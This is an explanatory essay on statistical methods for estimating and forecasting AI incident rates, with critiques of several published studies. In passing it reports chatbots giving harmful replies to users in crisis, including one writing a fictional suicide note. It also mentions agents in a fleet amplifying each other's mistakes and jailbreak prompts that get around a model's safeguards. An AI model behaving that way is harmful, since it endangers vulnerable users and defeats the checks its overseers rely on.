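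In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst can plot posterior draws of one parameter against those of another. The company's draws would lie along a narrow ridge, which becomes a straight downward line if both axes are logarithmic. Sampling programs move slowly along such ridges and may take a very long time to converge. An informative prior speeds them up, but Wieland and colleagues say it also hides the problem, so the analyst should use one only if it is based on real knowledge.

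Another simple check is to compare the posterior with the prior. Suppose the company considers every reporting probability from 0 to 100% equally plausible, and also every order of magnitude of the rate. After it takes the 12 incidents into account, the posterior for the reporting probability is identical to the prior. The posterior for the rate does differ from its prior, but its median of 0.6 incidents per million sessions depends on the prior's median reporting probability of 50%. If the company had instead considered every reporting probability from 0 to 10% equally plausible, the same record would have given a median rate of 6 incidents per million sessions.

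Vague priors can make the expected number of true events infinite. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) points out that this happens when a flat prior on the reporting probability is combined with either of two standard vague priors on the rate. In the paper's example, the rate is about 0.3 divided by the reporting probability. The flat prior gives enough weight to reporting probabilities near zero to make the average of this ratio infinite.

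### Failures across a fleet of agents

Other parameters can offset each other too, even when every incident enters the record. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a case that concerns companies running many AI agents at once. The two work at the US Federal Reserve, though they write in their own names. They discuss three reasons why many agents might fail together:

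- A shared cause affects all of them, such as a faulty update to the model they run on.
- One compromised agent passes the problem to others, for example through shared passwords.
- The agents respond to one another, so a mistake by some leads others to make it too.

All three causes produce clusters of failures, and we can't tell from the total number of failures over time which one produced them. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent's harm depends partly on the fleet's average, and *s*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of that dependence. The dependence multiplies the effect of any shared shock by 1 / (1 − s). Suppose the average harm jumps by 5 units. The cause could be a shock of 5 units with no imitation, or a shock of 2 units with s = 0.6, because 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5. Nagaraj and Lee compare this to the reflection problem, which the economist Charles Manski described in 1993. When the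 members of a group behave alike, an observer can't easily tell whether they influence each other or respond to the same circumstances.

The company needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. Running the agents on several different models makes a shared fault less likely but does not reduce imitation. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the agents shared no model but responded to each other more strongly in bad conditions, which occurred 3% of the time. Harm averaged 0.294 in the worst 5% of cases and 0.173 overall. Splitting the fleet into 16 groups that could not respond to one another reduced the difference between those averages from 0.121 to 0.023. The numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee have not fitted their risk model to a real fleet.

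They argue that separating the explanations requires a different study design rather than more data. For example, a company could randomly choose which agents may message each other. If imitation matters, agents cut off from the others should follow the rest of the fleet less closely. Logs of who contacted whom, and when, would probably also help, since the argument concerns fleet-wide totals.

Nagaraj and Lee consider the probability of a shared shock one of the most important parameters and one of the hardest to estimate, because a fleet's entire history may contain one such event or none. One event in five years is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about one in 200 years to slightly more than one a year. This non-identifiability is only practical, so a few more decades of records would help, but the company will have replaced its agents long before then. Nagaraj and Lee recommend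 asking experts for a value and testing how much the results change when it varies.

### Ways to measure the reporting probability

The company needs information from outside the count to separate the rate from the reporting probability. The most direct method is an audit, in which auditors find incidents by other means and check how many are in the record.

Reading random sessions would be far too slow, because at 3 incidents per million sessions, reviewers would have to read over 3 million sessions to find 10. Surveying users would be cheaper. Suppose a survey finds 50 genuine incidents, and 5 of them are in the company's record. The reporting probability is then about 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 22%, which puts the rate between about 1.4 and 9 per million. That range is still wide, and allowing for chance in the 12 recorded incidents would widen it, but the survey makes a rate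 of 30 per million very unlikely.

Analysts who can't afford an audit sometimes use the result of an earlier one. Mengesha and colleagues did this for investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 gives 1.24 million victims. But people who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than the typical fraud victim, and the surveys did not measure complaints to the FBI specifically. If the true share were 15%, there would be about 410,000 victims.

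Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases, without a survey. If one database has 60 incidents of some type, another has 100, and 20 appear in both, the first contains 20% of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 20% of all incidents of that type, the total is 60 / 0.20 = 300.

Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives an example from cancer registries where this condition fails. Death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the more severe cases, so they overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low.

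AI incident databases have the same problem because most of them rely on the press. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are newsworthy, and each of two databases independently records half of the newsworthy ones and none of the others. Each list then has 100 incidents, and 50 are on both. The estimate is 100 × 100 / 50 = 200, which covers the newsworthy incidents but misses the other 800. Missed matches between the lists bias the estimate upward instead, because they make the overlap look smaller.

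More lists allow weaker assumptions. Three lists give eight combinations, and the analyst can count the incidents in seven, all except those on no list. A common approach assumes that the association between any two lists is the same whether or not an incident is on the third. Another groups similar incidents, such as those of equal severity, and assumes that the lists are independent within each group. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) concludes that some lack of dependence between lists is always necessary, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) adds that lists with irreparable dependence can't identify the total. For AI incidents, comparing a press database with insurance claims or a company's support tickets would be more convincing than comparing two press databases.

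Complete records for part of the system can help estimate the reporting probability. Mandatory reporting can bring that probability close to one for the events it covers, as with California's collision filings. A company could get complete records on a small scale by reviewing every session from some of its customers. If those customers accounted for 2 million sessions and the review found 6 incidents, the company could directly estimate a rate of 3 per million. The rest of the record would then imply a reporting probability of about 10%, provided those customers resemble the others. In simulations by Stoner and colleagues, adding some complete counts improved the estimates more than using a stronger prior did.

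A new reporting law creates a natural experiment by changing the reporting probability on a known date. Suppose recorded incidents rise from one a month to five when the law takes effect, while use and the incident rate stay the same. The reporting probability must have risen about fivefold, but the company still doesn't know its level, because it might have gone from 10% to 50% or from 1% to 5%. The probability can't exceed 100% now, so it was at most 20% before, which means the incident rate is at least 1.5 per million.

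The assumption that the rate stayed the same may be wrong, because a company that must report its failures may also take more care to avoid them. Researchers studying early Covid policies faced a similar difficulty, since most infections went unrecorded and testing differed between places. *Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic* (2020) therefore derives bounds on a policy's effect on actual cases.

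**Informative priors.** Stoner and colleagues had no complete counts for tuberculosis in Brazil, so they based their prior on a World Health Organization estimate, drawn from separate studies, that the country's records included 84% to 91% of cases between 2012 and 2014. They centred the prior on a reporting probability of about 88%, with a 95% range from roughly 70% to 96%. They made it wider than the studies alone suggested because, in their simulations, a narrow prior that was wrong produced 95% ranges that contained the true counts much less than 95% of the time. They found that tens of thousands of cases a year may have gone unrecorded.

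Few AI harms have comparable studies. If an analyst makes up a prior for the reporting probability, that prior almost entirely determines the answer, even if the posterior looks like it came from the data.

### Reporting a range

If none of these remedies is available, the company can still estimate a range for the rate. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, advise against publishing a single estimate that rests on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. They use partial identification, which starts from weaker assumptions and finds the full range of values consistent with those assumptions and the data.

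They applied it to Illinois in April 2020, when about 0.5% of the population had been tested. With no assumption about the other 99.5%, almost any infection rate was possible. They then made three assumptions:

1. Everyone who tested positive was infected.
2. Between 10% and 40% of those who tested negative were infected anyway.
3. People without a test were no more likely to be infected than people with one, because doctors mostly tested those with symptoms.

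The infection rate among tested people is then at most the share of positive tests plus 40% of the share of negative tests. If a fifth of tests are positive, the limit is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 52%, and the third assumption extends it to untested people. The actual range for Illinois was 0.1% to 51.7%.

Such a wide range can still rule out some claims. In Italy, 12.5% of confirmed cases had died, but Manski and Molinari showed that at most 8.6% of all infected people had. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) narrowed the ranges with assumptions about how selective testing was. Assuming only that infected people were more likely than others to get a test ruled out death rates as low as those for flu, which people were then speculating about. Assuming a limit on how much more likely they were narrows the range much further, but is harder to defend.

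Similarly, if the company believes only that its reporting probability is between 1% and 50%, it can conclude that the incident rate is between 0.6 and 30 per million and that next year's true incidents will number between 36 and 1,800. It can also assume that people are at least as likely to report a severe incident as a minor one. If 3 of the 12 recorded incidents were severe, then at most a quarter of all incidents were, apart from chance variation. An insurer that multiplied the average recorded cost by the true number of incidents would therefore probably overstate the loss.

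### Comparing one year with another

A reporting probability that stays constant cancels out of a comparison over time:

measured change in rate = true change in rate × (later reporting probability / earlier reporting probability)

If the last factor is one, the company can find out whether its assistant is getting safer without knowing how many incidents it misses. Mengesha and colleagues build their method on this. They estimate how exposure and harm per unit of exposure have changed between two periods, and classify each type of harm by the direction of the two trends:

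| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

A harm is "unclassifiable" if one of the directions can't be established. Deepfake investment scams are an example. Complaints about investment fraud rose by a factor of about 1.5 between 2024 and 2025, and if the probability of reporting was constant, it cancels out of that ratio. But exposure is the number of scam attempts, and there is no good estimate of it, so the trend per attempt is unknown.

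The reporting probability may also change over time. For self-driving cars, an algorithm that searched for abrupt changes found five in California's mandatory filings between 2019 and 2025, but Abraham and colleagues found only two of those in the AI Incident Database. If press coverage had caught a constant share of incidents, more of the five should have appeared in the database, although its low monthly counts would hide some. An analyst can calculate how much the reporting bias would have to change to overturn a result, instead of assuming that the bias is constant. For example, if the measured rate has halved, the true rate could be unchanged only if the reporting probability has also halved.

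### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when Americans turn to them for support. The few matching entries in incident databases were almost no help.

They therefore used OpenAI's figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to their estimate of all American chatbot users, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's test results they then estimated how often the replies were harmful: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm per exposure was

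(4 / 12) / (2.4 / 4) ≈ 0.55

of its earlier level. Since exposure had tripled, they classified the harm as mitigating.

The calculation uses less evidence than it seems to. Mengesha and colleagues obtained harm by multiplying exposure by the share of harmful replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back. The share was 60% in 2024 and averaged 33% in 2025. The ratio of the two, 0.55, would change little even if the number of users and the 0.15% were both badly wrong, because they only determine how much weight each month of 2025 receives.

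Mengesha and colleagues also calculated a weight for each category. They assumed that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, and drew all four values at random many times. The weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". About 82% of the draws would count as mitigating, but the method then moves weight to "unclassifiable" if many draws point the other way, so the 58.6% is not the probability that harm per exposure fell.

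Drawing the four values independently also misrepresents the uncertainty. An error in the number of users would affect harm and exposure equally and cancel out, but independent draws treat it as two separate errors. The result depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The share of harmful replies in ordinary conversations was therefore probably much lower than the 60% found in the tests. Tests of this kind are also likely to exaggerate the older model's failures more than the newer model's, so the exaggeration would not cancel out when the two are compared. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. A test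 made up only of the older model's failures would give that model a failure rate of 100% and make the newer one seem far safer.

OpenAI's other figures also show an improvement, though its size varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% across several mental health topics. For suicide and self-harm, KRIS TV reported that they fell by about 65% according to OpenAI's internal figures, but were 52% lower than the older GPT-4o's when clinicians reviewed difficult test cases. The Decoder reported that compliance with OpenAI's rules in suicide-related tests rose from 77% to 91%.

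The only outside test found more harmful replies from the newer model, not fewer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave the same 120 prompts to GPT-4o and to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reports 63 harmful replies from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. The gap could be due to chance, and many of the prompts asked directly for harmful material rather than support. Futurism mentions a request for a fictional suicide note, which GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 wrote. The test came before OpenAI's October update, so it doesn't measure that update's effect, but it casts doubt on the assumption that harmful replies fell from 60% to 20% in August.

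Other chatbots may not have improved at the same time either. ChatGPT's share of use had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025. If the other chatbots' rate of harmful replies had stayed at 60%, harm per exposure would have fallen to about 0.73 of its 2024 level instead of 0.55.

The measurement itself also changes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is, and that safeguards can break down in long conversations, which a test with short ones would miss. OpenAI has since worked on recognising signs of risk that are spread over many messages. If it detects more of these signs, the 0.15% will rise even if users' behaviour stays the same. Anyone who compares 2025 with 2026 would then overestimate the growth in exposure.

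Harm per exposure probably fell, since all of OpenAI's figures point in that direction, but the 0.55 figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose the August model was no better than GPT-4o and the October model gave 52% fewer harmful replies, as the clinicians found. If use grew steadily during 2025, harm per exposure would have fallen only to about 0.8 of its 2024 level. With the same uncertainty factors, Mengesha and colleagues' method would then give "mitigating" a weight of about 18% and "unclassifiable" about 72%.

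## Does a close fit to past incidents make a good forecast?

Even when the records determine a model's parameters, the fitted values may reflect chance variation that won't repeat. Suppose a company's incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a constant mean of 3 a month, but the company doesn't know the rate is constant. One analyst gives every month its own rate. The best estimate of each rate is that month's count, so this model fits the past year perfectly. A second analyst uses a single rate, the average of the last 12 months. This rate misses most monthly counts by one or two.

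The first analyst has no rate for next month, so the forecast is the latest rate, which is this month's count. The forecast error is the difference between two independent counts, each with a variance of 3, so the mean squared error is 3 + 3 = 6. The second analyst forecasts the average of 12 counts, which has a variance of only 3/12, so the mean squared error is 3 + 0.25 = 3.25. Even someone who knew the true rate would have a mean squared error of 3, because next month's count is random.

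The same arithmetic works for models that use one rate for every three or six months and carry the latest one forward:

| Months per rate | Mean squared error on the past year | Mean squared error on next month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 2.75 | 3.25 |

The models that fit past incidents more closely made worse forecasts. Even the 12-month average has a misleadingly low error on past data, because the true rate would have had an error of 3 on the same data.

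A longer average isn't always better, though. If the true rate rose by half an incident every month, the 12-month average would lag six and a half months behind. It would be too low by 3.25 incidents, which adds about 10.6 to its squared error. A 3-month average would be too low by 1 incident, which adds 1. The short window fits the past more closely in both cases, so the company can't use the fit to determine whether the rate is constant or rising.

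### Few incidents and many choices

A model can fit noise through its parameters, but also through the analyst's choice of categories, time windows, measures of exposure, and dates at which a trend may break. Suppose a company sorts its incidents into 20 categories, each with a constant mean of 3 a month. In any given month, each category has an 8.4% chance of reaching 6 or more incidents, double its average, and there is an 83% chance that at least one category will. An analyst who looks through all the categories for a surge will therefore find one in most months.

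An analyst choosing among three time windows, four exposure measures and five possible break dates has 60 possible versions of an analysis. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a trend that isn't there, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. Real versions share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

The hidden Markov model that Abraham and colleagues fitted to self-driving incidents is an extreme case. Like the model of an agent's normal and degraded states, it infers an unseen state for each period, here a month. With six states it has 47 free parameters: 6 averages, 6 variances, 30 probabilities of moving from one state to another and 5 starting probabilities. The record contains only 75 incidents over 128 months, and 57% of those months had none.

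The monthly counts take only five values, from 0 to 4, so six states can give each value its own state. The model describes the counts in each state with a normal distribution, whose peak rises without limit as its spread shrinks. The fitting program can therefore keep raising the likelihood by narrowing each state's distribution around a single whole number. It did this here, and the average log-likelihood was above 2 per month, although the log of an actual probability can never be above 0.

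Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They "do not report formal model selection results", and they kept six states to match their six phases of risk "rather than for statistical optimality". However, a table in another appendix lists the number of states as the result of comparing models with two to eight states. A Poisson version, which they suggest for future work, would remove the unlimited likelihood but not the large number of parameters.

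Abraham and colleagues nevertheless count this model among three methods whose agreement strengthens their confidence in the pattern they found. The other two, clustering and change-point detection, barely agree with each other, scoring 0.025 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Abraham and colleagues say this is because the two methods measure different things, which may be true. But the comparison is a weak test if agreement supports the pattern and disagreement doesn't count against it. They also tuned the change-point method until its breaks lined up with known events, then listed that alignment as validation.

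The deepfake analysis has a similar problem with small numbers. Abraham and colleagues tested 22 laws, policies and other events by comparing the adjusted risk in the three months before and after each one. The biggest improvement followed a TikTok policy update in August 2020, and they conclude that early action by platforms worked. But the AI Incident Database was recording only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month then, so a typical six-month comparison would contain one or two incidents. Facebook's deepfake detection contest, eight months earlier, coincided with an equally large rise in risk, which they attribute to people discovering more misuse. They corrected for the number of tests, but that can't help if the significance of a single test depends on one incident.

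Their forecast for self-driving incidents came from a far simpler model, a weighted average of past months in which the latest month has a weight of about 5%. The latest month had 4 incidents after correction for late reports, but the model predicted 0.8 a month for the following year. As with the 12-month average above, the latest count has little effect on the forecast.

### Defences against overfitting

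The simplest defence is to use fewer parameters, which assumes that the omitted detail doesn't matter much. Shrinkage keeps the detail but pulls each estimate towards a common value, as pooling incident rates across customers does. If the company trusts its long-run mean of 3 and gives this month's count a weight of only 20%, the forecast error is 3 + 0.2² × 3 = 3.12. However, when the underlying rate changes, the forecast moves only a fifth of the way to the new rate in the first month.

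Information criteria charge a model for each parameter. The best known is Akaike's:

AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

A lower AIC is better, and an extra parameter lowers it only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The criterion assumes a fairly large sample, and that the analyst counts every quantity chosen by looking at the data. This count is easy to get wrong. For self-driving incidents, Abraham and colleagues report an AIC of 268.8 for the negative binomial model and 269.0 for the Poisson, which slightly favors the more complicated negative binomial. But those figures count two parameters for each model, and the negative binomial has a third, the dispersion, which they had chosen for its fit. Counting it raises the negative binomial's AIC to 270.8, so the Poisson has the lower AIC.

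A backtest measures forecast error directly. In a rolling backtest, the analyst fits the model to the records up to some date, forecasts the next period, then moves the date forward and repeats. If the analyst held out random months instead, they might "forecast" April with a model fitted to March and May, even though May's records wouldn't be available when making a real forecast for April.

Knowledge of later events can also leak into a backtest through the records. The AI Incident Database keeps revising its past totals, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. If an analyst backtests a forecast for 2024 with today's file, the model is fitted to some 2023 incidents that nobody had entered by the end of 2023. The analyst can avoid this by using a snapshot from that time, since the database has weekly snapshots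 from March 2021 onward. A backtest also assumes that the coming years will resemble the test years, and a model of the wrong form can pass if nothing in the test years exposes the flaw.

A forecast's error means little without a comparison, so forecasters also score a naive baseline, such as repeating last year's count or last year's growth. The strictest safeguard is to register a forecast before the outcome exists, so that the forecaster can't test 60 versions against the outcome and publish the one that worked. Registration requires a rule for settling the outcome that will still make sense when the forecast comes due. Such a rule is hard to write for AI incidents, because Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to choose categories that stay meaningful as the technology changes and still allow comparisons over time.

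### Scores and coverage

Probability forecasts need a proper score, one that gives forecasters the best expected result when they report what they believe. Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration instead. Suppose a forecaster earns points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happens, and believes an event is 70% likely. They would earn 0.58 points on average by saying 70% and 0.70 by saying 100%. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, is proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to what happened.

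One public forecast of AI incidents is suitable for such scoring. On behalf of the drug company Roche, Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many events in health care and biotechnology the OECD's monitor would record from February to May 2026. The same months had 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025. Forecasters on the site gave these probabilities:

| Recorded events | Crowd's probability |
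|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% |
| 75 to 104 | 7% |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | 2% |

The crowd thought both obvious baselines unlikely. Repeating last year's count gives 103, in a range the crowd gave a 7% probability, and repeating last year's growth gives 180, in a range it gave 2%. A count between 105 and 134 would give the crowd a Brier score of 0.12, where lower is better. A count of 165 or more would give it 1.53, much worse than the 0.80 from assigning all five ranges equal probability. The question specified the data source, industry filter and closing date in advance, which leaves little room to reinterpret the result.

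The usual check on a forecast given as an interval is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. Coverage alone rewards very wide intervals, so forecasters combine it with width. The interval score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 if the outcome is 15, and 50 if it is 22.

Short series say very little about coverage. Suppose a forecaster's "90%" intervals really contain only 70% of outcomes. The probability that they contain at least 9 of the next 10 is

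10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

so about one such forecaster in seven would appear well-calibrated. With 30 outcomes the test is much better. Intervals with a true coverage of 90% would contain at least 25 of them 93% of the time, and those with a true coverage of 70% only 8% of the time. Monthly forecasts would supply that many outcomes in two and a half years, though neighbouring months tend to go wrong together and so count for less. Large usage logs can supply outcomes faster still, and OpenAI has tested forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour against production traffic.

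### A forecast of the AI Incident Database

A small team at a 2025 hackathon made the most complete attempt so far to forecast incident counts in the AI Incident Database and score the result. They predicted that the database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030.

The team fitted a Poisson regression to the annual totals, giving recent years extra weight and letting the trend change slope in 2021. A second model divided each total among seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use. To get a range, they simulated many possible futures with a negative binomial distribution. Because 2025 was unfinished, they scaled up the count so far to estimate the full year. For example, if 60% of a year's incidents usually fall before September, they would scale a count of 180 by then to 300.

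In the backtest, the team forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only incidents from earlier years. Their baseline took the average of the previous three years and scaled it by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

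The model has the smaller average error, but the baseline was closer in two of the three years. The model's advantage comes entirely from 2024, when incidents surged and a three-year average was bound to lag. Another naive rule, which assumes the previous year's percentage growth will repeat, would have given 227 for 2024, an error of 12. That is about as good as the model, although choosing a baseline after seeing the results is also a way to overfit.

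The backtest was also easier than a real forecast. The team put the bend at 2021 because they had seen the counts rise from then on, which a forecaster at the end of 2021 could not have known. They switched off the scaling of part-year counts, so the backtest doesn't check the step that produced their figure for 2025. It also extends only one year ahead, while the headline forecast extends five.

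The team adjusted the width of their 90% intervals using the same three years of outcomes that they cite as evidence of good calibration. With a setting near 0.60, the intervals missed the 2023 outcome. At 0.686 they contained all three, so the team used 0.686. Even without this adjustment, containing all three outcomes would be weak evidence of calibration, since intervals with a true coverage of 70% would do so 34% of the time.

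The model's first real test was 2025. Its central forecast was 302 incidents, 17% below the 362 that Stanford HAI later counted. Part of the gap may come from a difference in counting, because the team counted 215 incidents for 2024 and Stanford HAI has 233. Scaling the forecast up by the same ratio gives 327, which is still 10% too low. The gap has since grown because editors have kept adding incidents dated 2025. The model has now been too low four years in a row, which would happen one time in 16 if it were equally likely to miss in either direction.

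The model predicts 438 incidents for 2026, which looks too low or too high depending on how one counts. The last entry that Atherton listed for January was number 1361, and the newest on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November was number 1828. That is about 49 new entries a month, or 590 a year, well above the forecast. But the model forecasts incidents by the date they happened, and only 72 of the first 122 entries in Atherton's list for May to July are dated 2026. If that share holds for the other months, the database had roughly 290 incidents dated 2026 by mid-November, when the forecast implied about 380. Entries added well into 2027 will raise the 2026 total, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

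The "6 to 11 times" increase forecast for 2030 is inflated because it uses the wrong baseline. The team divided both ends of the 90% interval for 2030, about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, by 215, which they call the 2025 figure but is actually their count for 2024. The interval is 4 to 8 times their own 2025 forecast of 302, and 3.5 to 7 times the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI counted.

The interval is also narrow for a forecast five years ahead. It covers average growth of 33% to 53% a year from a starting figure of 302. Stanford HAI's figures grew by 55% in 2025. Five more years at that rate would end above the interval, and five years at 30% would end below it. The model can't forecast a lasting decline, because the team required the number in every category to stay level or rise. The finding that all seven kinds of risk will grow therefore follows partly from that requirement.

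The category forecasts are also weak because the model gives extra weight to any category whose share has recently jumped. Some categories have about a dozen incidents a year, so many jumps will be due to chance. The category labels also come from language models, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight of them with two expert reviewers in a pilot study.

The team state that they forecast recorded incidents, not harm, and that one person compiled about half of the database's reports. To reach their central forecast of 1,902 incidents in 2030, editors would have to add more than five a day, about three times the pace of 2026. The forecast could fail because editors run out of time, even if AI harms grow as fast as predicted, or come true because software takes over the editing.

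### Scenarios that cannot be scored

Other published forecasts are harder to check. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) extrapolated the OECD monitor's monthly count of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The count had risen from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. They give three scenarios for 2030: more than 2,500 a month if AI adoption goes unchecked, around 1,000 with moderate growth, and a fall below current levels under strong regulation.

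They attach no probabilities to these scenarios, so a proper score can't be calculated, and almost any outcome would resemble one of the three. Their data also end just before the OECD changed its method in November 2024. The monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in April 2026, and the OECD's page showed about 19,011 in mid-November. The total therefore grew by 600 to 700 a month, which is below the 2024 peak, but these totals don't show how much of the difference comes from the new method.

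Cebrian and colleagues also use a fitted trend to estimate the effect of an intervention. In June 2023 an update to ChatGPT made it harder to use jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. They extended the earlier upward trend past that date and treated the gap between this projection and the actual number of prompts as the effect of the update. Their data start in December 2022, so the projection is based on about six months of data on a new and fast-changing activity. A backtest on those months, or on a similar chatbot that had no update, would show how far to trust such a trend.

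## What happens when the model has the wrong form?

A simple model avoids overfitting, but it may leave out whatever drives the incidents. Take a company whose AI agents work together on shared projects. Its incidents happen between pairs of agents, for example when one overwrites another's work. The number of agents grows with use, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of use. Over four quarters the company records the following:

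| Use (million tasks) | Recorded incidents | Constant-rate model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 |

The company doesn't know that pairs matter, so it divides 30 incidents by 10 million tasks and gets a rate of 3 per million. For a future quarter with 8 million tasks, it forecasts 24 incidents, but the true expected number is 64.

The interval around the estimate doesn't reflect the error from using the wrong form, and more data from the same range of use makes the company more confident in the wrong number. With 30 incidents, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 2.0 to 4.3 per million, which puts the expected count at 8 million tasks between 16 and 34. If the company pooled its records with those of 99 others that had the same pattern, the interval for the rate would shrink to between 2.9 and 3.1 per million, and the expected count would be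 between 23 and 25.

The usual checks would probably miss the problem too. If the constant-rate model were true, chance would produce a misfit at least as large as the one in the table about a third of the time. In a backtest, a model fitted to the first three quarters forecasts 9 incidents for the fourth, with a 95% range of about 3 to 18. The actual count, 16, is within that range.

The company would do better to let the data choose the power of use:

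expected incidents = c × use^γ

The best estimate of γ is 2, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.1, so a constant rate (γ = 1) remains possible. Across that interval, the forecast for 8 million tasks ranges from about 21 incidents to 170. This range includes the true value but is a poor basis for planning.

The numbers are invented, but agents do create risks by interacting. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list failures that testing one agent at a time would not reveal, such as agents reinforcing each other's errors instead of checking them, or losing information when they pass work along. Risk also may not grow with the square of use. In the risk model of Nagaraj and Lee, a fault that spreads from agent to agent has a threshold above which it can spread through much of the fleet, and records from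 below that threshold would contain only small outbreaks. If each affected agent passes the fault to 0.45 others on average, an outbreak reaches about 1.8 agents. Doubling the connections raises that to 10 agents, and a further 20% increase crosses the threshold.

### Adding the model's error to the equation

In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to account for a model's structural error. In simplified form, their equation is

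observation = model + discrepancy + noise

The discrepancy is the gap that remains between the model and reality even with the best parameter values. Unlike noise, it doesn't average out when the analyst collects more data. It varies with the conditions in an unknown way, so the analyst has to estimate a whole curve, usually with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. The analyst sets how far the curves typically are from zero and how quickly they bend, and the data then shift the estimated curve up or down where there are observations. History matching only adds a variance for the simulation's flaws, rather than estimating a curve.

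However, any parameter value can fit perfectly with a suitable discrepancy. In the example, a rate of 3 per million fits if the discrepancy is −2, −2, 0 and 4 in the four quarters. A rate of 2 per million fits equally well if the discrepancy is −1, 0, 3 and 8. The rate is again non-identifiable, this time because of the discrepancy instead of the reporting probability. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) concludes that the prior must constrain either the parameters or the discrepancy well.

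### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The model is a straight line:

work = β × effort

The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

work = 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort)

At very low effort, friction hardly matters, so the true value of β is 0.65. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates that an analyst gets by ignoring the discrepancy, with their standard deviations:

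| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

For effort between 0.1 and 4, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and almost seven with 91. The estimate also depends on the range of effort over which the analyst collects data. This can be a warning sign, because a physical constant shouldn't change with that range. The company's incident rate would change in the same way, from 3 per million when fitted to quarters with 1 to 4 million tasks to 6.7 per million when fitted to quarters with 5 to 8 million.

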